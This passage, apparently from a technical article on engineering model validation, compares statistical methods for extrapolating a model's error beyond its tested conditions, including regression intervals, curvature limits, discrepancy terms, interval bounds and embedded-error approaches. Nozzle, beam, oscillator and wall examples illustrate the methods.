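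Pfister and Bühlmann give a similar demonstration with two simulated datasets, one from a straight line and one from a curve. A line fitted to each has nearly the same typical error, 0.31 on the first and 0.30 on the second. Outside the range of the data, the fitted line still works for the first dataset but is badly wrong for the second.

Fitting a parabola would remove the bias in the nozzle case but make the interval much wider. With the same eleven tests and 0.1 K of scatter, the leverage at 20 MPa rises from 4.1 for the line to about 221 for the parabola, and the half-width grows to 3.4 K. If the true error isn't a parabola either, the prediction will again be biased.

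### A limit on curvature

Pfister and Bühlmann show that data alone cannot determine a trend outside the region they cover, so every extrapolation needs an added assumption. A straight-line trend is a very strong assumption. A weaker one is a limit on how sharply the error curve can bend.

Let *M* be the largest size that the second derivative of the error, the rate at which its slope changes, can have between the tests and the application point. If the engineer knows the errors at pressures *a* and *b* exactly and draws a line through them, the line's miss at *x*\* is at most

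(*M*/2) · |*x*\* − *a*| · |*x*\* − *b*|

The curve 0.01*x*² has a second derivative of 0.02 everywhere. With tests at 7 and 12 MPa, the limit is 0.01 × 13 × 8 = 1.04 K at 20 MPa but only 0.06 K halfway between the tests, which is why interpolation is much safer.

Testing closer to the application point, at 11.5 and 12 MPa, gives a smaller limit of 0.68 K. But *Upper bounds for the error in some interpolation and extrapolation designs* (2011) identifies extreme sensitivity to uncertainty at the tested points as the main defect of such schemes. This sensitivity is much worse when the tests are close together. If each measured error may be off by 0.1 K, the line through 7 and 12 MPa may be off by a further 0.42 K at 20 MPa, and the line through 11.5 and 12 MPa by a further 3.3 K.

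Armstrong and Kolesár's *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) combines the two sources of error in one interval. It calls an interval *honest* if it has at least the stated coverage for every curve within the limit *M*. The method calculates the worst bias that *M* allows and replaces the usual 1.96 multiplier on the standard error with a larger one that depends on the ratio of this bias to the standard error. Applied to the eleven tests with a known scatter of 0.1 K and *M* = 0.02, it gives a half-width of 1.41 K for the trend at 20 MPa. That is almost three times the half-width from the ordinary formula, but less than half of the 3.4 K from the parabola, because the method uses knowledge of the physics instead of estimating the curvature from a narrow range.

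The limit *M* has to come from the physics. Armstrong and Kolesár cite proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate *M* from the same tests and keep its coverage for all the curves in question. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) likewise calls this restriction fundamental. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) adds that choosing the settings by cross-validation on the same outcomes breaks the guarantee.

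Noisy data can set a lower limit on how sharply a curve bends but not an upper limit, because a sharper bend could always lie between the data points. In a simulated example in *Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization* (2007), the true curve's second derivative reached 157.9, but the data were compatible with a curve whose second derivative never exceeded 117.7. Using 117.7 as the upper limit would therefore have excluded the true curve.

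An engineer can sometimes derive a limit on the error's curvature from physics. In the council's falling-ball example, a model without air resistance underestimates the drop time. While the ball is well below its terminal speed, this error grows roughly as the 1.5 power of the drop height, so its curvature decreases with height. A limit that holds at the lowest tested height therefore also holds for higher drops. For the nozzle, an engineer would need a similar argument about what the model omits.

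For cases where nobody has such an argument, Pfister and Bühlmann propose the compromise of assuming that the slope (or a higher derivative) is no more extreme outside the data than inside. Between the nozzle tests, the metric falls by 0.07 K per MPa at first and then by 0.045 K per MPa. If the slope stays between those values, the metric at 20 MPa lies between 2.24 and 2.44 K. But the assumption could easily be false. The parabola through the same three points turns upward at 15.5 MPa and reaches 2.84 K at 20 MPa.

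*Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) shows that for a curve known only to bend upward, an honest interval at the edge of the data has a lower limit but no upper limit. The nozzle metrics bend slightly upward. If they were exact and the bend continued, the metric at 20 MPa would be at least 2.44 K, which is more than the 2.30 K on the fitted line. But the engineer needs an upper limit, which this assumption does not provide.

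### Where to test next

A fourth test can narrow the interval and reduce the bias, depending on where the engineers run it. The table's middle column assumes the scatter stays at 0.0243 K. The right-hand column shows how far the line is from the true error when that error includes a 0.01*x*² term and the measurements have no noise.

| Fourth test | Half-width at 20 MPa (K) | Miss at 20 MPa from curvature (K) |
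|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Repeat at 7 MPa | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Repeat at 12 MPa | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| New test at 16 MPa | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| New test at 18 MPa | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Any fourth test narrows the interval greatly, because a second degree of freedom cuts *t* from 12.71 to 4.30. Only the tests at higher pressures reduce the bias much, which is the main reason to test at 16 MPa rather than repeat the test at 12 MPa. An engineer who compared only the half-widths would see a modest difference between these two options and overlook the bias.

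If the trend were certain to be a straight line, the best plan within the old range would put about 62% of the tests at 12 MPa and 38% at 7 MPa, the two ends of the range. *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (2014) describes such plans for general polynomials and shows that the best plan for extrapolating differs from the best one for interpolating. Easterling warns that tests only at the two ends cannot reveal curvature. His own six tests could not reveal it either, and they had only about a 50% chance of detecting a 15% error in the model's slope. Ten tests at each end would have raised the chance to 90%.

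To check for curvature, Easterling suggests adding tests in the middle of the range and comparing their average with the average of the two ends. The number of tests needed depends heavily on the range. By his formula, with a scatter of 0.1 K, a 90% chance of detecting a curve of 0.01*x*² would take 33 tests at each of 7, 9.5 and 12 MPa, but only four at each of 7, 11.5 and 16 MPa. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore widen the range toward the application point before adding tests within it.

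A test at the nearest available pressure is not always the most relevant one, however. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest, 2023) describes a way to choose an experiment when nobody can reproduce the conditions of use. The method calculates how strongly the model's output depends on each parameter in the intended use, then selects the feasible experiment with the most similar pattern of dependence, in the hope that the model's errors will be similar too. The calculation uses the model itself, so it can't account for a process that the model omits.

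### Many application points, and cross-validation

A 95% interval covers one new observation at one application point. If an engineer needs the error at 20 pressures, the chance that all 20 intervals contain their observations is below 95%. It would be about 36% if the misses were independent, but the intervals share one fitted line, so they tend to contain or miss their observations together. If the trend is wrong, most of them may miss.

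A standard precaution is to divide the permitted 5% equally among the 20 intervals. With eleven tests, this raises *t* from 2.26 to about 4.1. With three tests, it raises *t* from 12.71 to about 255 and the half-width at 20 MPa from 0.97 K to more than 19 K.

The interval for one new case is also too narrow to cover nearly all future cases at the same point. In the pellet example with constant scatter, the upper end of the interval for one new shot is 437 meters per second above the estimate. To be 95% confident of covering 99% of all future shots, Easterling has to set the upper end 749 meters per second above the estimate.

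Ordinary *cross-validation* does not remove the need for these assumptions. It leaves out some of the tests, fits the line to the rest, and checks how well the line predicts the ones left out. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2018) explain in *Assessing Prediction Error at Interpolation and Extrapolation Points* that it is unsuitable when the prediction points are specified in advance, because it estimates the error for new cases of the same kind as the data. In the noise-free example with eleven tests, leaving out one test at a time gives a typical error of 0.03 K, but the line's error at 20 MPa is 1.08 K.

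Rabinowicz and Rosset's alternative starts from the fit at the tested points and adds a correction calculated for the prediction points. Its main version requires normally distributed data and a trend of the same known form at both sets of points, so it cannot detect a trend that changes outside the tested conditions.

Leaving out the highest pressures is a more relevant check than leaving out tests one at a time. If the engineer fits the line to the six tests from 7 to 9.5 MPa and predicts the error at 12 MPa, the prediction is off by 0.13 K. That is over four times the figure from ordinary cross-validation, but only about an eighth of the error at 20 MPa. The difference arises because the check extrapolates by 2.5 MPa and the application by 8 MPa.

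## Correcting the prediction or widening its interval

Roy and Oberkampf's area metric has no sign, so their procedure can only widen the interval around a prediction. Methods that keep the sign of the error also let the engineer shift the prediction. Suppose the nozzle model overpredicted the temperature in all three tests, by 3.1 K at 7 MPa, 2.89 K at 10 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa. An ordinary regression line through these signed errors gives the same estimate at 20 MPa as before, 2.30 ± 0.97 K.

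### Regressing the upper and lower bounds

Under ASME's V&V 20 standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, the analyst subtracts the measured value from the simulated one to get a signed difference, *E*. The *validation uncertainty*, *u*, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numerical, input and experimental uncertainties. The model's error at a tested condition should lie between *E* − *u* and *E* + *u*.

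An ASME subcommittee has been developing a supplement that extends this range to untested conditions. Peltier, Ghia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, describe the method:

1. Fit one line to the upper bounds, *E* + *u*, and another to the lower bounds, *E* − *u*, giving more weight to tests with a smaller *u*.
2. Extend both lines to the application point.
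3. For each line, estimate the uncertainty that comes from the scatter around it and from its uncertain coefficients.
4. Combine this with the numerical uncertainty at the application point, again as the square root of the sum of squares.
5. Raise the upper bound and lower the lower bound by the combined uncertainties.

As a rough illustration, if *u* is 1.4 K in every nozzle test (twice the standard error of ten measurements), the two lines reach 3.70 K and 0.90 K at 20 MPa. If the measurement errors are independent between tests, each line is uncertain by a further 4.1 K at that pressure (1.4 K times the square root of the leverage, 8.76). Including the numerical uncertainty of 0.86 K raises this to 4.2 K, so the model's error could be anywhere from −3.3 to 7.9 K.

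That range is almost six times as wide as the ordinary prediction interval, but it is more believable. Its width depends partly on the engineers' own assessment of their tests, so the uncertainty cannot vanish just because three points happen to line up, as it can with the ordinary interval.

One weakness of the method is that its upper and lower bounds can cross when extrapolated. Suppose the validation uncertainty were 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0 K at the three pressures, because the instruments work better at high pressure. The two lines would cross at 17 MPa, and at 20 MPa the "upper" bound would be below the "lower" one. An analyst would have to notice this and correct it, for example by holding the validation uncertainty constant beyond the last test.

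Peltier and colleagues also assume that the uncertainties in the tests are unrelated to those at the application point, which is doubtful if the engineer uses similar grids for both. They further assume that the conditions of use are known exactly. In the wind tunnel, the supply temperature varies and the radius is uncertain, so the engineer would have to add the effects of both.

The supplement was apparently still unpublished in early 2026. ASME's *Proceedings of 2025 Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Symposium* (2025) includes the paper on the method, under a new title, but not the supplement. ASME's March 2026 list of standards has no regression supplement, only V&V 20 (now called VVUQ 20) and VVUQ 20.1, which covers global assessments.

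The subcommittee organized a test of the method, which ASME's *Challenge Problem* describes, at a 2025 workshop on the flow around the Eppler 387 airfoil. Participants were to fit the regression to errors in lift, drag and pitching moment at six angles of attack, then estimate the errors at three other angles for which measurements also exist. They were to do this for two turbulence models with very different errors, to see whether the method works for both.

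### The discrepancy term

In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed estimating a model's error and its uncertain parameters together. In a simplified form, their equation is

*y*(*x*) = *m*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*

Here *y* is the measurement, *m* is the model's output with parameters *θ*, and *ε* is measurement noise. The *discrepancy term*, *δ*, is the true value minus the model's output at the best values of *θ*. The analyst adds *δ* to the output, so its sign is opposite to that of the model's error.

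Kennedy and O'Hagan describe *δ* with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. Its defining property is that the curve's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses a prior mean (usually zero for a discrepancy), a prior standard deviation *σ*, and a rule for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. A common rule for points a distance *D* apart is

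*ρ* = exp(−*D*² / 2*ℓ*²)

where *ℓ* is the *correlation length*. Points much closer together than *ℓ* have nearly the same value, and points much farther apart are almost independent.

Suppose one test shows that the error is exactly *d*. At a distance *D* from that test, the standard formulas for correlated normal variables give an expected error of *ρd* and a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²). The table applies these formulas to the nozzle's error of 2.8 K at 12 MPa, with *σ* = 3 K and *ℓ* = 4 MPa.

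| Supply pressure (MPa) | Correlation with the test | Expected error (K) | Standard deviation (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 2.47 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.97 |

By 20 MPa, the test has almost no influence, so the estimate is close to the prior mean of zero and the prior spread of 3 K. Using all three tests, each with a measurement uncertainty of 0.7 K, barely changes this, giving an expected error at 20 MPa of 0.32 K, with a 95% range of −5.5 to 6.1 K.

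A correction based on this process therefore fades with distance from the tested conditions, leaving the engineer with the model's uncorrected output, even though the model predicted temperatures that were too high in every test. That may be sensible if nobody knows whether the bias persists. But the spread also stops growing, so the interval at 60 MPa is no wider than the one slightly beyond 20 MPa, whereas the interval around a straight line widens without limit. Analysts usually estimate *σ* from the test errors, so an interval based on *σ* will be too narrow if errors are much larger under new conditions.

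The result also depends heavily on the correlation length. With *ℓ* = 20 MPa instead of 4, the single test at 12 MPa gives an expected error of 2.6 K at 20 MPa and a standard deviation of 1.2 K. Three tests spanning 5 MPa provide little evidence of which length is right. An analyst can also use a straight line as the prior mean, so that the estimate returns to that line instead of to zero, but this again assumes that the trend stays straight.

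### Why parameters and discrepancy are hard to separate

For any value of the parameters, some discrepancy will make up the difference between the model and the measurements, so the data alone cannot determine both the parameters and the discrepancy. Statisticians call this an *identifiability problem*.

A model might compute the force of a spring as its stiffness times its stretch. Engineers measure forces of 3, 6 and 9 newtons at stretches of 1, 2 and 3 centimeters. A stiffness of 3 newtons per centimeter with no discrepancy fits these results perfectly. So does a stiffness of 2 newtons per centimeter with discrepancies of 1, 2 and 3 newtons. More tests between 1 and 3 centimeters would not distinguish between these two explanations if the results followed the same pattern.

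How the force is split between the stiffness and the discrepancy hardly affects predictions within the tested range, because the two parts add up to the same force either way, but it matters when extrapolating. At 10 centimeters, the first fit predicts 30 newtons. The second predicts 20 newtons plus the discrepancy, and if the discrepancy is modeled as a zero-mean Gaussian process that has returned to nearly zero by then, the total is close to 20. The predictions differ because only the force assigned to the stiffness keeps growing with the stretch.

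The analyst's prior assumptions determine how the fit divides the force. A prior that favors small discrepancies would pull the fit toward the stiffness of 3. A separate measurement of the stiffness would be better evidence but is often impossible.

Nuclear safety analysis has this difficulty on a large scale. Codes that simulate water and steam in a reactor's cooling system use *closure models*, empirical formulas for the exchange of mass, momentum and energy between the water and the steam. Engineers develop these formulas from tests that typically isolate one phenomenon. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters*, point out that when a code applies these formulas under different conditions, its users no longer know how accurate the formulas are.

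Most of the closure models can't be measured directly, so analysts infer their parameters from the code's output, and several combinations of values may fit about equally well. If the parameters compensate for part of the model's error in a test facility, both the parameters and the fitted discrepancy may be wrong for a reactor.

PREMIUM, an international benchmark completed in 2015, gives some idea of how much such inferences vary. Participants from sixteen institutions in eleven countries studied the reflooding of a reactor core after a major loss of coolant. They inferred the uncertainty of their codes' parameters from tests at a German facility, then checked the results against French tests they had not seen. Wu and colleagues report that the inferred uncertainties differed widely among codes and methods, mainly because the participants had no agreed procedure.

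PREMIUM did not include the modular Bayesian approach, a descendant of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, so its results are evidence about inferring parameters, not about the discrepancy term itself. The modular approach estimates the discrepancy and the parameters in separate stages, which can stop one from distorting the other during the fit but provides no information about the discrepancy under untested conditions.

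### Bounds that enclose every error

Crespo (2014), in *A New Perspective for the Calibration of Computational Predictor Models*, raises a different objection to the discrepancy term, that it is specific to one model and one output. An analyst who calibrates a component therefore can't use the resulting uncertainty in a model of the whole system, even if the two models share parameters.

Crespo's alternative is an *interval predictor model*, which gives an interval instead of a single number for each set of conditions. The analyst lets every parameter vary within a range and takes the lowest and highest outputs as the bounds. An optimization finds the parameter ranges that make the interval as narrow as possible on average while enclosing every observation. The method does not require normally distributed noise.

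Crespo's demonstration fits a deliberately imperfect two-parameter model to 50 observations. A conventional prediction interval around the least-squares fit misses more than 60% of them because it does not account for the error in the model's form. The interval predictor model encloses all 50 by construction. Its average width is 2.25 when the parameter ranges are centered on the least-squares values. Optimizing the center as well reduces the width to 1.96.

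Only a few extreme observations determine these bounds. In the version centered on the least-squares values, a single point sets the size of the parameter ranges, so one faulty measurement could widen the interval everywhere. Crespo suggests enclosing only a chosen percentage of the observations when the data contain outliers.

An analyst can apply the same idea directly to validation errors by finding an upper and a lower line that enclose all of them with the smallest average gap. For the nozzle, the upper line passes through the errors at 7 and 12 MPa, and the lower line through those at 7 and 10 MPa. At 20 MPa, the lines give a range of 2.19 to 2.32 K, which is far too narrow to be credible because it makes no allowance for the errors another test might produce.

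With more data, such bounds can come with a guarantee. For two lines with four coefficients in total, fitted to *N* independent tests, the average chance that a new error falls outside them is at most 4/(*N* + 1). This limit is about 8% for 50 tests but 100% for three, so three tests give no guarantee. The guarantee also requires the new case to come from the same population as the tests, so more tests between 7 and 12 MPa wouldn't extend it to a use at 20 MPa.

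### Carrying a signed bias to new conditions

In *Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation applied to the Sandia Cantilever Beam* (2018), Vicente Romero of Sandia National Laboratories extrapolates the error through the model's physics. The analyst first measures the model's bias, including its sign. The analyst then finds a change in one of the model's parameters that would remove the bias in the test, scales that change to the new conditions, and reruns the model.

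The demonstration uses beams fixed to a wall at one end and loaded at the other. The material softens as it warms, but the model omits this softening. Romero calibrates the model's stiffness using four beams at 20°C, tests the model against two beams at 60°C, and predicts the deflection at 80°C. The goal is a cautious upper limit on the deflection that 97.5% of beams will not exceed.

At 60°C, the model gives an upper limit of 0.362 meters, while the limit inferred from the two test beams is 0.701 meters. Lowering the stiffness by 78 gigapascals, a little over a third, raises the model's limit to 0.707 meters. The temperature rise from 20 to 80°C is 1.5 times the rise from 20 to 60°C, so Romero multiplies the change in stiffness by 1.5. The model then gives an upper limit of 1.278 meters at 80°C.

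Because the change in stiffness doesn't really correct the model's physics, Romero puts a wide interval around the result. The lower end, 0.707 meters, is the model's prediction with the original, unscaled change. The upper end, 1.849 meters, is as far above the central estimate as the lower end is below it, a choice Romero calls somewhat arbitrary. The interval contains the true value of about 0.8 meters, but only near its lower end, and its width of 1.142 meters is greater than the true value.

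Most of the excess comes from having only two test beams. The true value at 60°C was about 0.41 meters, not 0.701, so the method treated a large allowance for scarce data as model bias and extrapolated it. Scaling the shift in deflection directly by 1.5, without going through the stiffness, would have given about 0.88 meters. That is much closer to the truth and still conservative, though one example can't show which approach is better in general.

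Romero adjusts a parameter so that the correction responds to other changes in the beam's use. A softer beam bends more when it is longer or carries a heavier load, and the model already calculates by how much. Romero considers this more robust than adding a fixed amount to the deflection or multiplying it by a fixed factor. However, the adjustment applies only to the quantity the analyst chose it for, and it may make the model's other outputs worse.

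Whether or not the engineer corrects the bias, the model's predictions under other conditions have to include the uncertainty of the validation tests. Romero argues in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* (2005) that if this uncertainty were left out, poor experiments would make a model easier to accept. How far one can extrapolate depends on how quickly the model needs recalibrating as conditions change, and Romero knew of no quantitative way to measure this.

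### The same errors used both ways

The methods give very different ranges for the nozzle model's error at 20 MPa, although they all start from the same three errors.

| Method | Range for the error at 20 MPa (K) |
|---|---|
| Straight line with a 95% prediction interval | 1.33 to 3.27 |
| Upper and lower bounds, as in the V&V 20 draft | −3.3 to 7.9 |
| Gaussian process with a correlation length of 4 MPa | −5.5 to 6.1 |
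| Narrowest pair of enclosing lines | 2.19 to 2.32 |

Whatever the range of the estimated error, the engineer must still decide whether to correct the prediction or widen its interval. The straight line gives an estimated error of 2.30 ± 0.97 K for the model's prediction of 85.3 K. Bias correction subtracts 2.30 K from the prediction, giving 83.0 ± 0.97 K. Uncertainty widening leaves the prediction at 85.3 K and allows for an error of up to 3.27 K (2.30 + 0.97) in either direction.

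The next table shows what each choice implies for the requirement that the air have at most a 5% chance of falling below 80 K. It uses the run-to-run standard deviation of 2.84 K and leaves out the numerical error and the uncertainty in the radius. The last two rows show the results if the model had instead been too cold in the tests by the same amounts.

| Errors in the tests | Treatment | Average temperature (K) | Chance of falling below 80 K |
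|---|---|---|---|
| Model too warm | Correction | 82.0 to 84.0 | 8 to 24% |
| Model too warm | Widening | 82.0 to 88.6 | 0.1 to 24% |
| Model too cold | Correction | 86.6 to 88.6 | 0.1 to 1% |
| Model too cold | Widening | 82.0 to 88.6 | 0.1 to 24% |

When the model was too warm, correcting the prediction and widening its interval give the same lower limit of 82.0 K, so neither shows that the tunnel meets the requirement. But correction supports the stronger conclusion that the tunnel will fail, since even in the best case it has only an 8% chance of meeting the requirement, while widening leaves open the possibility that the tunnel is fine.

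Correcting the prediction and widening its interval lead to different decisions when the model was too cold. Correction raises the predicted temperature, and the tunnel passes easily. Widening ignores the evidence that the model predicted too low and still gives a 24% chance of falling below the limit, so the engineers might pay for a larger heater they do not need.

The case for widening is that the error might change sign. Correction brings the prediction closer to the truth only if the actual error has the expected sign and is more than half the estimated size, here 1.15 K. Suppose the model is too warm in the tests but 1 K too cold at 20 MPa, where the true temperature is 86.3 K. Correction would increase the error from 1 K to 3.3 K, and the true temperature would fall outside the corrected interval but inside the widened one.

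An engineer who corrects a prediction at 20 MPa is therefore trusting a line through three points more than a model built on the physics of the flow. The correction is easier to defend between 7 and 12 MPa, where tests on both sides show the sign of the error. Farther out, a physical explanation for the bias, such as a known heat loss that the model omits, would help justify it.

The widened interval always contains the whole corrected one, so widening never loses coverage relative to correcting. But the widened interval is also less precise, and in the nozzle case it is 3.4 times as wide. Wu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in nuclear safety analysis. Analysts used to assume worst-case conditions throughout, which left large safety margins but made the simulations inaccurate and nuclear power less economical. In the late 1980s, they began to replace this practice with realistic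 predictions and explicit uncertainties.

As a compromise, an engineer can stretch the interval only in the direction of the estimated error, so that it runs from the uncorrected prediction to the far end of the corrected interval. For the nozzle, this gives 82.0 to 85.3 K. Another option is to accept only corrections that make a prediction less favorable, which suits safety decisions but would distort a comparison between two designs.

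The choice between correcting and widening matters most when the errors are large and consistent. With three tests and a more realistic scatter of 0.7 K around the line, the half-width at 20 MPa would be about 28 K, so the corrected interval would be ±28 K and the widened one ±30 K. Both would be too wide to help anyone decide whether to run the tunnel.

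## Methods that avoid extrapolating the output error

To use error regression, engineers need measurements of the output they want to predict and a reason to think that the trend in the model's errors will continue. They often lack one or both. With some methods, engineers instead look for the error inside the model, or use the model to relate the output of interest to others that they can measure. They can also estimate the missing measurements and compare the model's predictions with those estimates.

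### Agreement on one output is weak evidence about another

Suppose a model of a house's heating overestimates the heat loss through the walls by 300 watts on a cold day and underestimates the loss through the windows by the same amount. The model's total is correct. Both losses are proportional to the temperature difference between inside and outside, so the two errors cancel on every other day too, and measuring the total more often will not reveal them. But an owner who uses the model to decide whether to replace the windows will underestimate the savings.

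*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) argues that a comparison with data shows only that a model can predict the measured quantities under the measured conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term describes the error in only one output, so it does not solve this problem. The heating model would need a second discrepancy term for the window loss, and the analyst could not fit or test that term without measurements of the loss.

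Some critics conclude that no one can validate a model of a natural system, since a false model can agree with the available data. In *Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities*, Moser, Terejanu and colleagues (2012) accept this logic and aim only to decide whether a model is accurate enough for a particular use. They think even this requires the analyst to have some knowledge of where the model's errors come from, as well as data.

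### Placing the error inside the model

Many engineering models combine a well-established theory with a rougher formula for a quantity the theory doesn't supply. In a model of a building, the theory is the balance of forces. Applying it requires the stress inside each beam, which engineers usually calculate by assuming that stress is proportional to strain (how far the material stretches relative to its length). That assumption is an *embedded model*, and it is the likely source of error.

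Write the theory as

*B*(*u*, *τ*, *x*) = 0

where *x* stands for the conditions, such as the building's shape and loads, *u* for its state, such as the displacement of each part, and *τ* for the stress. The embedded model supplies an approximate stress, *τ*ₘ. Oliver and colleagues add an uncertain error, *η*, to this stress instead of to the output:

*B*(*u*, *τ*ₘ + *η*, *x*) = 0

*y* = *Y*(*u*, *τ*ₘ + *η*, *x*)

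*q* = *Q*(*u*, *τ*ₘ + *η*, *x*)

Here *y* is an output that engineers have measured, and *q* is the output they want to predict. The same *η* appears in all three equations, so measuring *y* helps them learn about *η* and therefore predict *q*.

This arrangement also makes some extrapolations much safer than they look. A planned tower may be taller than any building engineers have tested, but the formula for stress depends only on local quantities such as strain and temperature, and engineers can test small steel samples over a wide range of both. If the strains in the simulated tower stay within that range, the engineers extrapolate only the balance of forces. Moser and colleagues consider such a prediction reliable.

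The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the uncertainty in the parameters, the measurements and *η* with probability distributions.
2. *Calibrate* the embedded model and *η* using Bayes' theorem, preferably with simple experiments that involve only one embedded model.
3. *Validate* the result by checking whether each measurement, including those from the calibration, is a plausible outcome of the model with all its uncertainties.
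4. *Assess the prediction* by asking whether *q* depends on anything the data have not constrained, and whether any embedded model has left its tested range.

In the third step, Oliver and colleagues use the model to calculate the probability of an outcome less likely than the one observed. They treat a value below 0.05 or 0.01 as a sign that the model and its uncertainties cannot explain the measurement.

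The last step addresses errors that a comparison with data can miss. Suppose the prediction depends strongly on the rate of a chemical reaction that hardly affects any of the measurements. The model could pass every test with the wrong rate, so the prediction would be only as good as the analyst's prior knowledge of that rate.

An earlier method by Ivo Babuška and colleagues checks for this kind of sensitivity by calibrating the model separately to different datasets and comparing the resulting predictions of *q*. Moser and colleagues consider it valuable but too narrow, because it works only if the model can fit each dataset by itself, and many engineering models cannot.

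### The oscillator example

Oliver and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a mass attached to a spring and a damper. The analyst's model is

*mx*″ + *cx*′ + *kx* = 0

where *m* is the mass, *x* its position, *c* the damping coefficient and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Newton's second law is the reliable theory, and the formulas for the spring and damper forces are the embedded models. The model is wrong because the fluid in the real damper warms up as it absorbs energy, which lowers *c* during the motion.

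The analyst has simulated measurements of position, taken once a second for eight seconds, for masses of 1 and 2, and must predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5. Nobody has measured speed, so there are no speed errors to regress. The possible conclusions depend on what the analyst knows about the damper, and Oliver and colleagues work through three cases.

In one case, the analyst believes that the model is exact apart from the unknown values of *k* and *c*. Calibration with the mass of 1 gives a stiffness of about 2.95 (the true value is 3) and a damping coefficient of about 0.8. The model's errors are small compared with the motion but much larger than the measurement uncertainty. At several points in time, the plausibility score is about one in a million or less, even though the analyst calibrated the model to these measurements. Oliver and colleagues reject the model for extrapolation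 because nothing in it explains these errors or indicates how large they would be for a heavier mass.

In another case, the analyst knows that the damping formula is at fault but not why, and so gives *c* a probability distribution wide enough to account for the data. Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate, because the analyst does not know how the width of that distribution should change with the mass.

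In the remaining case, the analyst has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the damper's temperature, and therefore the damping, should vary less. If this is right, a distribution of *c* fitted to the mass of 1 is wider than necessary for a mass of 5, and the prediction will be conservative. This case uses the same statistical model as before with a new physical explanation.

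The analyst can partly test this explanation. The model calibrated with the mass of 1 has plausibility scores of about 0.4 or more for that mass and similarly good scores for the mass of 2. Recalibrating with the mass of 2 reduces the standard deviation of *c* from about 0.041 to 0.023, as the explanation implies. The true maximum speed for a mass of 5 then has a reasonable likelihood under the model's prediction.

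This is a fairly easy test because the maximum speed depends little on the damping, which is the doubtful part of the model, and more on the spring, for which the analyst already had the right formula. With *k* = 3 and *c* = 0.8, the model gives a maximum speed of 2.66 for a mass of 5. Raising the damping by 10% lowers that speed by 1.4%, while raising the spring's stiffness by 10% increases it by almost 6%. The argument about temperature is also incomplete. A heavier mass should keep the damper cooler, which raises the average damping as well as reducing its variation, but the analyst's hypothesis covers only the variation.

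### The need for a known source of error

The main objection to this method is that it requires knowledge engineers may not have. In the oscillator example, the analyst had to know which part of the model was wrong, and also needed a hypothesis about the cause and a way to test it. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that if an unforeseen process affects the prediction but not the measurements, their procedure can neither detect it nor show that the tests were inadequate. There is also no general rule for choosing the form of *η*.

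Purely data-driven models lack the structure that the method depends on. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, contrast conventional simulations, which start from conservation laws, with machine learning, which finds relationships in data that may not be causal. A neural network trained only on input-output pairs contains no separate theory that engineers can trust under new conditions. The whole network is in effect an embedded model, so once its inputs leave the range of the training data, no reliable equation can carry an error term to the new conditions.

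Some engineers build hybrid models, which keep the conservation laws and use a trained network only to supply a missing formula, such as the one for stress in a material. They could then represent the model's error as an error in the network's output and check whether the network's inputs stay within its training range.

### Hills's meta-model

In *Roll-up of Validation Results to a Target Application* (2013), Richard Hills of Sandia National Laboratories uses the model's equations to look for a combination of measured outputs that responds to changes in the inputs in the same way as the output of interest. He then applies the same combination to the errors in those outputs.

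Let *g* be the model's output at the application point and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ its outputs in *n* tests. The analyst varies the inputs and parameters by the same amounts in every simulation and records how much each output changes. A regression finds the weights that best satisfy

Δ*g* ≈ *w*₁Δ*f*₁ + *w*₂Δ*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙΔ*f*ₙ

If the validation errors are *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the estimated error at the application point is

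*e*(*x*\*) ≈ *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

The outputs do not have to be the same kind of quantity. For example, an engineer might want the heat flow through a wall but have only two thermometers inside it. Suppose the wall is 0.3 meters thick and conducts 1 watt per meter per kelvin, with the thermometers 0.1 and 0.2 meters from the inner surface. The model assumes surface temperatures of 50°C inside and 20°C outside, which gives 40°C and 30°C at the thermometers and a heat flow of 100 watts per square meter (W/m²). The analyst varies the surface temperatures in the model:

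| Change in the model | At 0.1 m | At 0.2 m | Heat flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner surface 3 K warmer | +2 K | +1 K | +10 W/m² |
| Outer surface 3 K warmer | +1 K | +2 K | −10 W/m² |

Weights of 10 and −10 reproduce both changes in heat flow. If the thermometers read 41°C and 29°C, the model's errors are −1 K and +1 K, so the estimated error in the heat flow is 10 × (−1) − 10 × 1 = −20 W/m². Correcting for it raises the prediction from 100 to 120 W/m². The corrected prediction is exactly right if the surfaces were at 53°C and 17°C.

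But the same readings could have another cause. If the surface temperatures were correct and the middle third of the wall conducted only 0.75 watts per meter per kelvin, the thermometers would also read 41°C and 29°C, but the true heat flow would be 90 W/m². The correction would then move the prediction in the wrong direction and triple its error, from 10 to 30 W/m². The basic assumption in *Validation Hierarchy and Aggregation to Target Application (Roll-up)* (Hills, 2013) is that models that behave alike have approximately similar errors. The weights describe how the model responds to the changes the analyst tried, and an error with a different cause need not follow the same pattern.

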